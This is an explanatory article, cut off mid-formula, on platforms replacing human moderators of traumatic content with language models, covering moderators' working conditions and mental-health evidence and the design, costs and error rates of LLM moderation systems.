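# Using Language Models to Take Over Traumatic Content Review

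## Disturbing review work and how platforms organise it

Content moderation means deciding whether material that users post online breaks a platform's rules or the law, and then acting on that decision. Software does a good deal of this, and human moderators do much of the rest. A platform, or often an outside contractor, pays them to review posts that software or other users have flagged. Much of what they see is banal, but some of it is disturbing. Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years, lists terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse among the material she saw (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

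Repeated exposure to other people's suffering can cause trauma symptoms, a condition known as secondary trauma. That risk is one argument for automating content review, and cost is another. Since 2023, companies have moved a growing share of this work to large language models, general-purpose AI systems that process instructions and text, and usually images or video frames as well.

### Who looks at the material

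Platform moderators are the most visible of several groups who review disturbing material. Analysts at hotlines such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation assess the public's reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Police examiners go through seized phones and computers. Data labellers tag text, images and video, some of it violent or sexual, for training AI models. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the labour-rights group Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 moderators and labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines.

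Facebook alone had roughly 15,000 moderators in late 2020, according to Tech Brew's *Machine learning moves up the moderation stack* (2020). Many moderators work for contractors rather than for the platforms themselves. *The People Behind the Screens*, from the union federation UNI Global Union, lists Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance among the contractors, and Amazon, ByteDance (TikTok's parent), Meta and Microsoft among their clients. The contractors concentrate the jobs in lower-wage countries.

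Contracting can also affect who sees the most graphic material. Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed eleven TikTok workers in London, with a union's support, for *Unveiling*, which describes a two-round review queue. Moderators in places such as Nairobi, whom TikTok hired through Teleperformance, reviewed the most graphic videos first, and moderators in London reviewed what was left. After TikTok dropped the two rounds, the London moderators began to see more of the graphic material for the same pay.

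### A moderator's shift

Moderators work through a queue of items and judge each one against a written policy, with a target for speed and a score for accuracy. A public rule against "graphic violence" leaves too many cases open, so platforms write longer internal guidelines with definitions, exceptions and examples, and often keep them secret. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its review software lets moderators search the rules, highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and shows definitions on screen.

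Moderators have little time for each decision. Those in India had to review about 1,500 items in eight hours, or one every 15 to 20 seconds, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Gebrekidan's interviewees started with a target of 1,000 videos a day, which later became 172 an hour, or 21 seconds a video. They had to watch each one to the end, mostly at double speed, so any clip longer than about 40 seconds put them behind. A moderator in Colombia reported an even faster pace, 7 to 12 seconds a case and 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). Those figures do not quite fit together, since 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take little more than three hours, but all three sources describe decisions made in seconds rather than minutes.

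The London workers estimate that only around 3 per cent of the videos in their queue are graphic. At 1,000 videos a day, that is still about 30, and they appear without warning between dance clips.

Moderators have accuracy targets as well as speed targets. At TikTok in London the threshold was 90 per cent. When two people disagreed about a post, a quality analyst decided, and a moderator who fell below 90 per cent three times in a row was put on a "performance improvement plan", which one interviewee described as a route to dismissal. Newton, reporting for The Verge in 2019 on the Facebook contractor Cognizant in Arizona, found that people could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, describes software used in parts of Asia and Africa to monitor data workers' keystrokes, errors and output in real time. A moderator's accuracy score measures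 agreement with another person's reading of the policy, which matters when a company compares a model with "human accuracy".

The pressure to work quickly also affects moderators' decisions. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India, and Chatterjee watched some of them work by screen-share. The moderators took the quick cases first and left the complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and reducing its visibility took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that targets and software shape human review, which is the standard people use to judge automated review.

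### One reported post, from upload to appeal

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, gives the fullest public description of the whole process. The description is a simplified composite based on discussions with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube. Suppose someone uploads a video of a man being beaten in the street.

Automated systems first compare the file with databases of known banned material. A match would stop publication, but this video is new, so it goes live within seconds. A classifier then estimates how likely the video is to break a rule. If the estimate were high enough, the platform might take the video down at once, with no person involved. The estimate is middling, so the video stays up. A viewer reports it, choosing "violence" from a list of reasons.

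According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), the company routes each report by language or type of violation to a review team with the right training. Meta orders the queue by weighing how severe the potential harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation, rather than relying only on time of arrival. These criteria can conflict. Ofcom gives the example of a probably vicious post with 100 views an hour and a possibly mild one with 10,000 and rising. Whichever the moderator opens second continues to cause harm while it waits. Users can still watch the beating video until a moderator reaches it, though the platform may show it to fewer of them.

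The moderator who opens the video can remove it, leave it up or escalate it to a more specialised colleague. (Escalation can also mean the earlier step in which an automated system passes a case to a person.) The caption may matter as much as the pictures, because the same footage might be a boast by the attackers or evidence from a witness. If the moderator removes the video, the platform may also ban the uploader temporarily and refer illegal material to the police. The uploader can usually appeal, and a reviewer then rechecks the video and either confirms the removal or restores the post. On some services, the person who reported a video can appeal if it stays up.

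Two features of this process affect how much people have to see. First, several people may watch a disputed video, since each escalation and appeal adds a viewing. Second, the queue has no natural end. Ofcom points out that once moderators have dealt with the reports and the classifier's most confident flags, a larger pool of less certain items remains, some of which break the rules. A platform that automates half its decisions can cut moderation hours or assign its moderators to that pool, and only cutting hours is sure to reduce how much they see.

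### What each technology can recognise

Hash matching is the narrowest of the three methods. The platform reduces a file to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and checks it against a list of hashes of known material. Some hashing methods also catch close copies, such as a resized image. Shared lists exist for CSAM and for terrorist material, and a match spares people from judging the same file again. But hash matching can't detect a new video until somebody has identified it and added its hash to the list.

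A classifier can assess new material. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it scores how closely a new item resembles the violating ones. In August 2022 the AI company OpenAI released a set of text classifiers that check for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Classifiers are fast and work best where violations look alike. They do worse on harassment, where the same words can be a threat or a joke between friends. If the rules change, developers may also need to get new labels and retrain the classifier.

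With a language model, the platform can supply its policy in ordinary prose along with the post. The model can then take account of a caption, a quotation or an exception for news reporting, and the platform can change the rule by editing the text. For the beating video, hash matching would find a re-upload, a classifier could detect that the footage looks violent, and a language model could also assess whether the caption condemns or celebrates the attack, though it may get this wrong. Classifiers and language models also overlap in practice. OpenAI built its 2022 classifiers from its GPT language models, and companies can use a large model's decisions to train a small, cheap classifier.

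### Measuring mistakes

All these systems make two kinds of error. They flag some harmless items (false positives) and miss some harmful ones (false negatives). Four measures describe the results, and an invented example shows how they relate.

Prevalence, the share of content that breaks the rules, is 1 per cent if 1,000 of 100,000 posts are violations. In this example, a system flags 1,200 posts, of which 800 are violations.

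- Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rules: 800 / 1,200, or 67 per cent. The other 400 are false positives.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags: 800 / 1,000, or 80 per cent. The 200 it missed are false negatives.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, on a scale from 0 to 1: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would be 99.4 per cent here, only slightly above the 99 per cent that a system would score by flagging nothing.

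Precision depends strongly on prevalence. If the same system reviews another 100,000 posts with only 100 violations among them, it still finds 80 per cent of the violations (80 posts) and still wrongly flags about 0.4 per cent of the harmless posts (about 404). Its precision drops from 67 to about 17 per cent. Real platforms are closer to this second case. They usually measure prevalence by views, and Ofcom cites figures of about 0.08 per cent of views for bullying and harassment on Facebook in 2023 and 0.03 per cent for all violations on Snap in late 2022. Results from a test set in which half the posts are hateful are therefore a poor guide to how many harmless posts a model would remove in daily use.

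Platforms can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall and usually lowers precision. F1 weighs the two equally, which may suit a benchmark but seldom suits a moderation decision, because missing a suicide threat is worse than deleting a joke.

### From outsourced reviewers to language models

As social media grew in the 2000s and 2010s, companies turned to contracting firms for people to review users' posts. Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, named this work commercial content moderation, and in 2019 she published *Behind the Screen*, the first book-length ethnography of the people who do it. The book drew attention to workers whom non-disclosure agreements had helped to hide. Roberts, Wood and Eadon argue that computational moderation systems still depend heavily on such people,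 who check the models' results and step in when the models fail.

From about 2016 the large platforms used classifiers alongside human moderators, at first mostly for spam and blatant violations. The pandemic sped this up. Platforms had fewer moderators at work in early 2020, and York and McSherry recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) that platforms rapidly adopted automated processes. In August 2020 Facebook announced in *How We Review Content* (2020) that it would use automated systems first across all types of violation. By that autumn machine learning was also sorting the queue for human reviewers.

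OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposed using language models for this work. GPT-4 was then the company's leading model. The method starts with a written policy. Experts choose and label a small number of examples, which OpenAI calls a golden set. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it. GPT-4 relabels the examples and the experts revise the policy until they are satisfied. They can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller model to handle large volumes of content.

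OpenAI promised that GPT-4 would make labels more consistent, allow policy changes in hours instead of months, and "relieve the mental burden" on human moderators. It published no measurements of moderators' exposure or health to support the last claim. It acknowledged that the model might carry biases from training and wanted people to keep checking its output and handling complex edge cases. Semafor reported that in the company's own tests, GPT-4 performed worse than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones. Because some contractors offer little training, the comparison with lightly trained moderators may have mattered more to buyers.

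Platforms moved to automated review faster in 2025 and 2026. Elton reports that TikTok, which announced cuts to its London moderation staff in August 2025, removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them through automated detection. The figure excludes videos that people watched and decided to keep. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* quotes a March 2026 statement in which Meta announced AI systems that would take on work including "repetitive reviews of graphic content". By June, insiders told the *Financial Times*, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review that year, and cuts of more than 90 per cent were possible for some types of content. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) relays the report, including an expected saving of billions of dollars a year.

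Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who says the public disapproves when moderation traumatises people but complains about lost jobs and accountability when AI does the work, "traumatising nobody". The "nobody" is doubtful, because people may have labelled disturbing examples to train the model, and people still review the cases it cannot settle. Those cases could be less disturbing than the old queue or much more so. Users are also harmed when a model leaves up a threat or deletes a witness's video. It has not yet been shown whether moving the work to models reduces human harm without creating worse harm elsewhere.

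## What the work does to the people who do it

### Secondary trauma and burnout

Researchers have documented secondary trauma in police officers, social workers and lawyers as well as in content moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, cite a review of research on lawyers with traumatised clients, in which secondary trauma was associated with heavier exposure and with the lawyer's own history of trauma. The symptoms resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive images, nightmares, constant alertness and emotional numbness. Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, exposure through a screen can count towards a PTSD diagnosis only if it was work-related.

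Empathy partly explains why the work harms moderators. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, point out that moderators empathise with victims and feel responsible for protecting other users, even though they were never at the scene. People also learn fear by watching others come to harm, and that fear can spread to harmless things. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that a former Facebook moderator in Nairobi came to dread dotted patterns after seeing a picture of maggots in a decomposing hand.

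Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness after prolonged demands, and it can develop without exposure to disturbing content. Savio and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures both burnout and secondary traumatic stress. The items on secondary traumatic stress include how often people feel "on edge" because of their work helping others, and the burnout items include the statement "I feel overwhelmed because my work load seems endless". Among the 311 new moderators in the study, people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other (the correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match).

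Working conditions such as quotas, low pay and job insecurity can themselves harm moderators, and they would remain even if a language model took over every graphic video. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, draws on Kenyan court records about Sama, a contractor that moderated Facebook for Meta in Nairobi. Former workers describe a time limit that fell from 70 to 50 seconds an item, pay of about $2.20 an hour and monitoring to the minute. Supervisors sometimes called people into the office when they applied for sick leave. Many had signed non-disclosure agreements that prevented them from telling a therapist what had caused their symptoms.

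Spence and DeMarco's survey hints that such conditions matter. Half of the 89 respondents who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, although the new job was presumably more disturbing. Their employer ran a counselling service designed for moderators, which may be part of the reason.

### How many moderators are unwell

Good figures are scarce. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) describes only a few very recent studies, with little agreement on what to measure.

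Spence and DeMarco surveyed the moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry. Of about 200 moderators, 160 answered. Most were men, most lived in Asia, and their average age was just under 30. They completed the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and other distress in the past week and is scored from 0 to 40. They also completed a 17-question scale of secondary trauma and a short scale of general wellbeing.

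On the CORE-10, 24.4 per cent of the moderators surveyed scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2 per cent in a study of students. A third scored 13 or more, a level typical of clinical depression. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general-population sample that Spence and DeMarco cite. The survey also found that 28.8 per cent had low wellbeing. These are screening scores, not diagnoses. The survey had no comparison group, such as call-centre workers in the same cities, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from moderation.

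The high response rate limits how far the missing answers could have distorted the result. If none of the 40 or so people who did not reply had moderate to severe distress, the overall share would be about 20 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be about 40 per cent.

The same researchers' earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found moderate to severe distress in 34.6 per cent of respondents, but no such limits can be placed on that figure. The survey was anonymous, online and not tied to a particular company, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. People whom the job had hurt had more reason to take part, and some respondents may never have been moderators.

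Self-selection may not explain the whole ten-point difference. Respondents to the open survey were older, more of them were European, and they had moderated for more than four years on average, compared with 21 months at the company. The longer exposure could have done them more harm. A company that lets academics survey its staff may also treat its staff better than most companies do. And the company survey reached only people who were still in the job, so it missed anyone who had become ill and left.

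### Exposure and symptoms

Spence and DeMarco also asked moderators how often they saw content that distressed them. Forty-six said daily, 34 weekly, nine monthly, and 71 less often or never. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, the researchers found that the daily group scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than the combined weekly and monthly group, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often or never. On the secondary trauma scale, which runs from 17 to 85, the differences were 8.7 and 8.9 points. General wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups.

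The paper calls this a dose–response effect, which also appeared in the earlier survey. But in the company figures, nearly all the visible difference is between daily exposure and everything else. Subtracting one comparison from the other leaves only about 0.2 points, on either scale, between weekly or monthly exposure and rarer exposure. The estimates are imprecise, however. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4.5-point difference runs from 0.6 to 8.4, so a more gradual relationship is still possible. Even with daily exposure, 16 of those 46 moderators scored in the healthy or low range.

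A bigger problem is that the exposure measure counts content that people *found* distressing, so it depends on the viewer as well as the queue. A moderator who is already anxious or sleeping badly may find more videos distressing, and the symptoms would then raise the reported exposure. A survey taken at a single time cannot show whether the symptoms or the exposure came first. The most graphic queues may also have had tighter targets or less supportive managers, and the analysis did not adjust for either.

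The survey could also understate the effect, because the people most harmed by daily exposure may have already resigned.

### Counselling and resilience training

About two-thirds of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey used the company's wellbeing service at least occasionally. Their secondary trauma scores were somewhat lower than those of colleagues who never used it, but their distress and wellbeing scores did not differ significantly. The moderators' own views of the service were more positive, with 61 per cent of respondents saying it made them feel valued or heard and 40 per cent saying it improved their mental health. People in a bad state have more reason to seek counselling, so comparing users with non-users could hide a real benefit.

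Trust in the service was much more strongly associated with symptoms than use of it was. Nearly a third of the moderators worried at least somewhat about confidentiality, and they had higher distress, higher secondary trauma and lower wellbeing than the rest. They may have held back in sessions, or distress may have made them less trusting.

Savio and colleagues followed moderators over time, an advantage over both surveys. Savio and colleagues all work for TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed the participants. The 311 moderators mainly reviewed highly graphic material, and nearly all were in South-East Asia or India. TaskUs gave them paid time for a resilience programme that taught practical skills, such as ways to calm the nervous system, and attendance was 80 to 90 per cent. The moderators answered questionnaires in their first three months, after 5 to 10 months, and after 11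 to 16 months.

Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly. Among the 131 people who completed all three questionnaires, the average score went from 20.2 to 20.4 to 21.2, on a scale from 10 to 50 where scores up to 22 count as low. Burnout rose by 1.2 points between the first and last, and satisfaction from helping others fell by about 1.6. Both changes were small but statistically significant.

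This is evidence against the idea that graphic review quickly makes most people ill. The results for those 131 are consistent with anything from a slight fall in secondary traumatic stress to a rise of roughly 2.7 points, so a large average rise is unlikely. But TaskUs offered the programme to everyone, so there was no control group to show whether it helped. The company also screens applicants with a psychological test meant partly to reduce the risk of secondary trauma, so its moderators may have been unusually resilient from the start. Moderators answered the first questionnaire about two months into the job on average, too late to capture any early jump in symptoms.

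The loss of participants also makes the stable scores harder to interpret. The published averages imply that the 180 people who did not answer the third questionnaire had a burnout score of about 19.4 on the second, compared with 17.7 for those who did. Some had started the job too late to reach the last survey. Others may have resigned or declined to answer, and Savio and colleagues could not tell which. If the more strained moderators were the ones who quit, the scores stayed stable partly because those moderators were no longer included.

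### Diagnoses and lawsuits

Some moderators can become severely ill even when averages are stable. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no relevant psychiatric history. In five years as a moderator, she had seen material including sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had suffered daily panic attacks, intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She was intensely afraid for her son's safety and avoided being around him. Psychological treatment and sertraline, an antidepressant, only partly relieved her symptoms.

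One patient's case cannot show how common such an illness is, but it is evidence about the cause, because the content of her symptoms matched that of her work. A strict quota can exhaust people, but it would not explain why they become terrified that someone will hurt their child.

The largest set of diagnoses comes from the Kenyan litigation. In December 2024 lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, on former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama. Stockwell reports that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for assessment and that Kanyanya classed 81 per cent of them as having severe PTSD. That is about 117 people, or 63 per cent of all the claimants even if none of the 41 who weren't assessed had severe PTSD. Many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating, according to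 the affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Odongo reports that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication such as sleeping pills.

These rates are far higher than those in the surveys, for several possible reasons. The claimants had chosen to sue, each seeking 50 million shillings for mental distress. They had lost their jobs, and some were migrants who said Sama had brought them to Kenya without proper work permits. Kanyanya concluded that moderation was the main cause of their illness, but the job involved long shifts, secrecy and time pressure as well as the videos.

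However, exposure may explain much of the difference. Kanyanya's patients described seeing murders, suicides and child abuse for eight to ten hours every day. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, hate speech was the most common type of harmful content, and over 40 per cent of moderators saw distressing material less than once a month, if at all. A psychiatrist's examination is also stronger evidence of illness than a self-completed questionnaire. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation, but said that its contracts set expectations for counselling and training, and that moderators can blur graphic images.

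The Kenyan case has moved slowly. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, filed the first suit in 2022, and a larger group followed in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but lost on appeal in September 2024 (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). In April 2026 the employment court ordered a Meta director and witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination on disputed statements (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on the injuries. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and for investigations of the companies (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026). A separate group of 30 former moderators has also sued (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn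 over trauma, exploitation claims*, 2026).

Moderators elsewhere have had clearer results. The trade publication Verdict reports that in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who had developed mental health conditions, settling a case that former moderator Selena Scola had brought. Because the case was settled, no court decided what had made them ill. Spence and DeMarco note that a Spanish court did attribute one moderator's mental health condition to the work. A ruling about one person's illness doesn't show how much healthier a company's staff would be if they saw half as much traumatic content.

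### What less exposure might achieve

If the association in Spence and DeMarco's survey is entirely causal, moving all 46 daily viewers to weekly or monthly exposure would lower their CORE-10 scores by about 4.5 points each. The average for the whole company would fall from 10.7 to 9.4, which is still twice the general-population figure. The remaining gap might come from the workload, the moderators' age and location, or the exposure that was left.

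If there really is a step at daily exposure, how a company shares out the remaining work also matters. If a language model takes over 80 per cent of a graphic queue that ten moderators review five days a week, the company could leave two people on the queue full time and move or dismiss the other eight. Fewer people would see the material, but those two would see as much of it as before. Alternatively, all ten could review the queue one day a week each, so that nobody has daily exposure. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating content types and adding compulsory breaks. They doubt that AI filtering alone does much, since moderators still have to review the flagged material. Weekly exposure may have meant a single bad clip for their respondents, so their survey cannot show whether a full day of graphic videos each week is as tolerable.

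A randomised trial could answer such questions. Savio and colleagues argue against one for their own programme because the control group would have to go without a safety measure in a job with known risks. They suggest comparing different programmes instead. Their objection is much weaker for a trial of automation, because the control group would keep working as moderators do now, with the usual support. A company that introduces a model gradually could choose at random which teams get it first.

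Pay, targets, staffing and counselling would have to stay the same in both groups. If managers raised the quota when the model arrived, researchers could not separate its effects from those of the faster pace. They would need software logs of what each person watched, including its severity and duration, rather than people's recollections of how often they felt distressed. Clinicians who did not know which moderators had the model would assess everyone before the change and for at least a year afterwards, including anyone who resigned or lost their job. A full count would also include the labellers and red-teamers who see disturbing material while building and testing the model. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares their risks with those of moderators.

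A large contractor has enough staff for this trial. Given the spread of scores in Spence and DeMarco's survey, about 40 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4.5-point difference on the CORE-10. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 200 in each group, and randomising whole teams instead of individuals would raise both numbers. For the trial to support the claim that automation protects moderators, symptoms would have to improve more in the teams with the model than in those without it, including among the people who handle the cases it passes on. A lower average score among the remaining staff would not be enough, because it could just mean that unwell staff had left.

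## How a language model judges a post

A language model spares moderators only the posts it can judge without their help. To have a post judged, software combines its contents with the platform's written policy in a prompt, which is the model's input. The model then produces a label, often with a reason or a confidence score, and other software converts that output into an action.

In an invented example, a local newspaper posts a photograph of a market after a bombing, with injured people visible. The caption reads: "Rescue workers at the central market this morning. Nine people are in hospital."

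### From the post to the prompt

For this post the software needs only the picture and the caption, but a video takes more work. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that gives the model a set of frames along with the video's title, the region, the user's nickname and profile text, a transcript of the speech and any on-screen text. The software picks frames at even intervals. If it took one every four seconds, a one-second shot would have a one in four chance of being included. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a violation confined to a single frame may be missed.

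The model cannot consider anything the software does not give it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky without the surrounding conversation or linked pages. They point out that a reply may be rude only when read with the post it answers.

The policy comes next, and it can be long. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's and more than 26,000 in Meta's, most of them detailed rules for enforcement rather than definitions or principles. A prompt can also be very short. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a one-sentence definition of rudeness and asked for a yes or a no. Detail seems worth including, since it made the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested flag fewer harmless posts and slowed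 them only a little. One model handled 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with the label definitions alone.

For the market photograph, suppose the policy has three rules:

1. Remove images of people whom violence has killed or seriously injured.
2. Exception: if the post reports, documents or condemns the event, keep it up behind a warning screen.
3. The exception does not apply if the post praises the attack or mocks the victims.

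### From the output to an action

The prompt requires one of three labels (remove, warning screen or allow), the rule behind the label, and a confidence from 0 to 100. The picture shows injured people, so rule 1 applies. The caption reports the event, so rule 2 also applies, and it does not praise the attack. The model outputs "warning screen", rule 2, confidence 84. If the caption celebrated the bombing, the model should label the same picture "remove" under rule 3.

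The model's output is only text, so it has no effect on the post until the platform acts on it. The platform sets the threshold for each action. It might apply warning screens automatically at 80 or above but require 95 for a removal, since a wrong removal does more damage, and send everything less certain to a moderator. The photograph gets its warning screen without a moderator having to look at it.

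A language model can also take a post out of the review queue. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) quotes a 2024 statement by Meta that it used language models to remove items from review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. This saves moderators time, but the posts it clears are mostly harmless.

A platform can instead use the model to check a classifier's decision before removing a post. Meta said in January 2025 that it had started doing this for some content. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged 1,200 posts, of which 800 were among the 1,000 real violations. Suppose a language model checks all 1,200 and clears 300 of the 400 harmless posts, but also wrongly clears 40 of the 800 violations. Precision rises from 67 to 88 per cent, and recall falls from 80 to 76 per cent. The check can't recover the 200 violations the classifier missed, because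 the language model never receives them. It also helps less if both models make the same mistakes, such as treating a film still as a real attack.

This kind of check mainly protects users. If the classifier would have removed the posts automatically, moderators would have seen them only on appeal.

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it consistently does better than existing methods. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

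### Why editing the text changes the rule

A conventional classifier learns only from people's labels and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, "never actually sees the safety policy". Wisniak notes that learning the rules indirectly introduces inconsistencies. If the labellers misread a rule, the classifier learns their mistake.

If the platform decides to remove news photographs in which an injured person's face is recognisable, it can add a sentence to rule 2, and the change applies from the next post. It does not have to collect labelled faces and retrain a classifier, because the language model already learned from its general training what an injury, a face and a news report are. The prompt only has to specify which combinations the platform allows.

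Editing a rule can also change decisions that nobody meant to change, because models are sensitive to small differences in wording. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword a policy without changing its meaning, labelled the same posts under both versions, and examined the posts whose labels differed. The differences tended to occur where the policy was ambiguous. They then clarified the text and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed closely (F1 above 0.9). A platform could run the same check before putting an edited rule into use.

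Examples can partly replace written rules. Majumdar and colleagues also tried prompts that contained past moderation decisions, ten for each label, and the best model did about as well as it had with the full written policy. But each prompt included dozens of extra posts, many with images, and the model that had processed 49 posts a minute slowed to about ten.

### Designs and their costs

The simplest design is a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt. It needs no training data, so a small platform can start in a day, but it is expensive to run on every post. Yang and colleagues put the cost per million videos at $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and $180 for their own much smaller model. At 100 million videos a day, the daily cost would be about $344,000 for Gemini and $18,000 for the smaller model.

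ByteDance's cheaper approach is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. It fine-tuned a small language model on a million videos that people had already judged, and the model now outputs "approve" or "violation", along with the policy broken. Such a model can learn how a platform applies its rules in practice, including unwritten habits. Its drawback, which classifiers share, is that it learns from past decisions, and those reflect past rules.

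As a partial remedy, ByteDance keeps a continuously updated set of descriptions of about 100,000 past violations and adds the three most similar to the prompt for each new video. In a simulation, this raised recall on hard-to-catch violations from 51.1 to 53.6 per cent but lowered precision from 85.4 to 78.3 per cent. The change is worthwhile only if missing a violation is much worse than removing a harmless video.

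Some developers have trained models to follow whatever policy a customer supplies. One such model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which handles only text and writes out its reasoning before it gives a conclusion. OpenAI tested it on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) reports scores of 46.3 per cent for the larger version and 43.6 per cent for the smaller. The scoring method partly explains these low figures. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86 per cent of the time would get all five right only about 47 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a platform with a stable rule and plenty of examples may have no reason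 to switch.

CoPE, from the company Zentropi and researchers at Stanford, is smaller and outputs a single 0 or 1 in less than a fifth of a second. Its developers trained it on the same posts under contradictory policies. A post might count as hate speech under a strict policy and as acceptable under a permissive one, so the model had to use the text of the policy rather than learn what hate speech usually looks like. In the developers' own English-only tests, it reached an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech but 0.73 on harassment.

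Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. This would be a problem for the market photograph even if CoPE could process images, because whether a post "documents or condemns" an attack depends partly on the author's intention. The platform would have to rewrite rule 2 to refer to what is on the screen, such as a caption that gives the place and time of the event. People who wanted to spread graphic pictures could soon learn to add such a caption.

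Shieldstral does accept images. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) reduce moderation to yes-or-no questions, so the photograph would need one question about injuries, another about reporting and a third about praise, and the platform's software would combine the answers. They trained the model on about 54 million examples. Many paired the same text with a question that fitted it and with one that almost did. For example, a threat of arson might be paired with a question about another kind of harm. On a test of unfamiliar categories, the model scored an F1 of 91.3 per cent, close to the 94.1 per cent scored by the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times Shieldstral's size.

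Majumdar and colleagues got a much worse result. Shieldstral flagged 34 per cent of a random sample of Bluesky posts, though people had judged only 2.7 per cent of the sample unsafe. The two findings are compatible because the developers tested whether the model could tell one kind of harm from another, while almost all the posts in a random sample are harmless. A model can be good at distinguishing harms and still flag many harmless posts.

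Any of these models costs less to run if a filter first selects what it reviews. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter at TikTok that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and passes on only those that resemble them. It kept 97.5 per cent of the traffic from reaching the language model and cut computing costs to 1.5 per cent of the cost of running the model on everything. OpenAI does something similar for its own products, using small, fast classifiers to find material on subjects such as self-harm and then applying a reasoning model to it. Even so, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of all computing in some recent launches.

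The filter limits what the whole system can catch. If it passes on 90 per cent of violations and the language model recognises 90 per cent of those, the system finds 81 per cent. The filter is especially likely to miss a new kind of violation, because the bank may contain nothing similar until someone adds an example.

### What a confidence score means

The market photograph's score of 84 was a number that the model wrote out on request. Wang and colleagues and Calvi and colleagues calculate a score instead. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a number to every word it could produce next. The software takes the numbers for "yes" and "no", here called z, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

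score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

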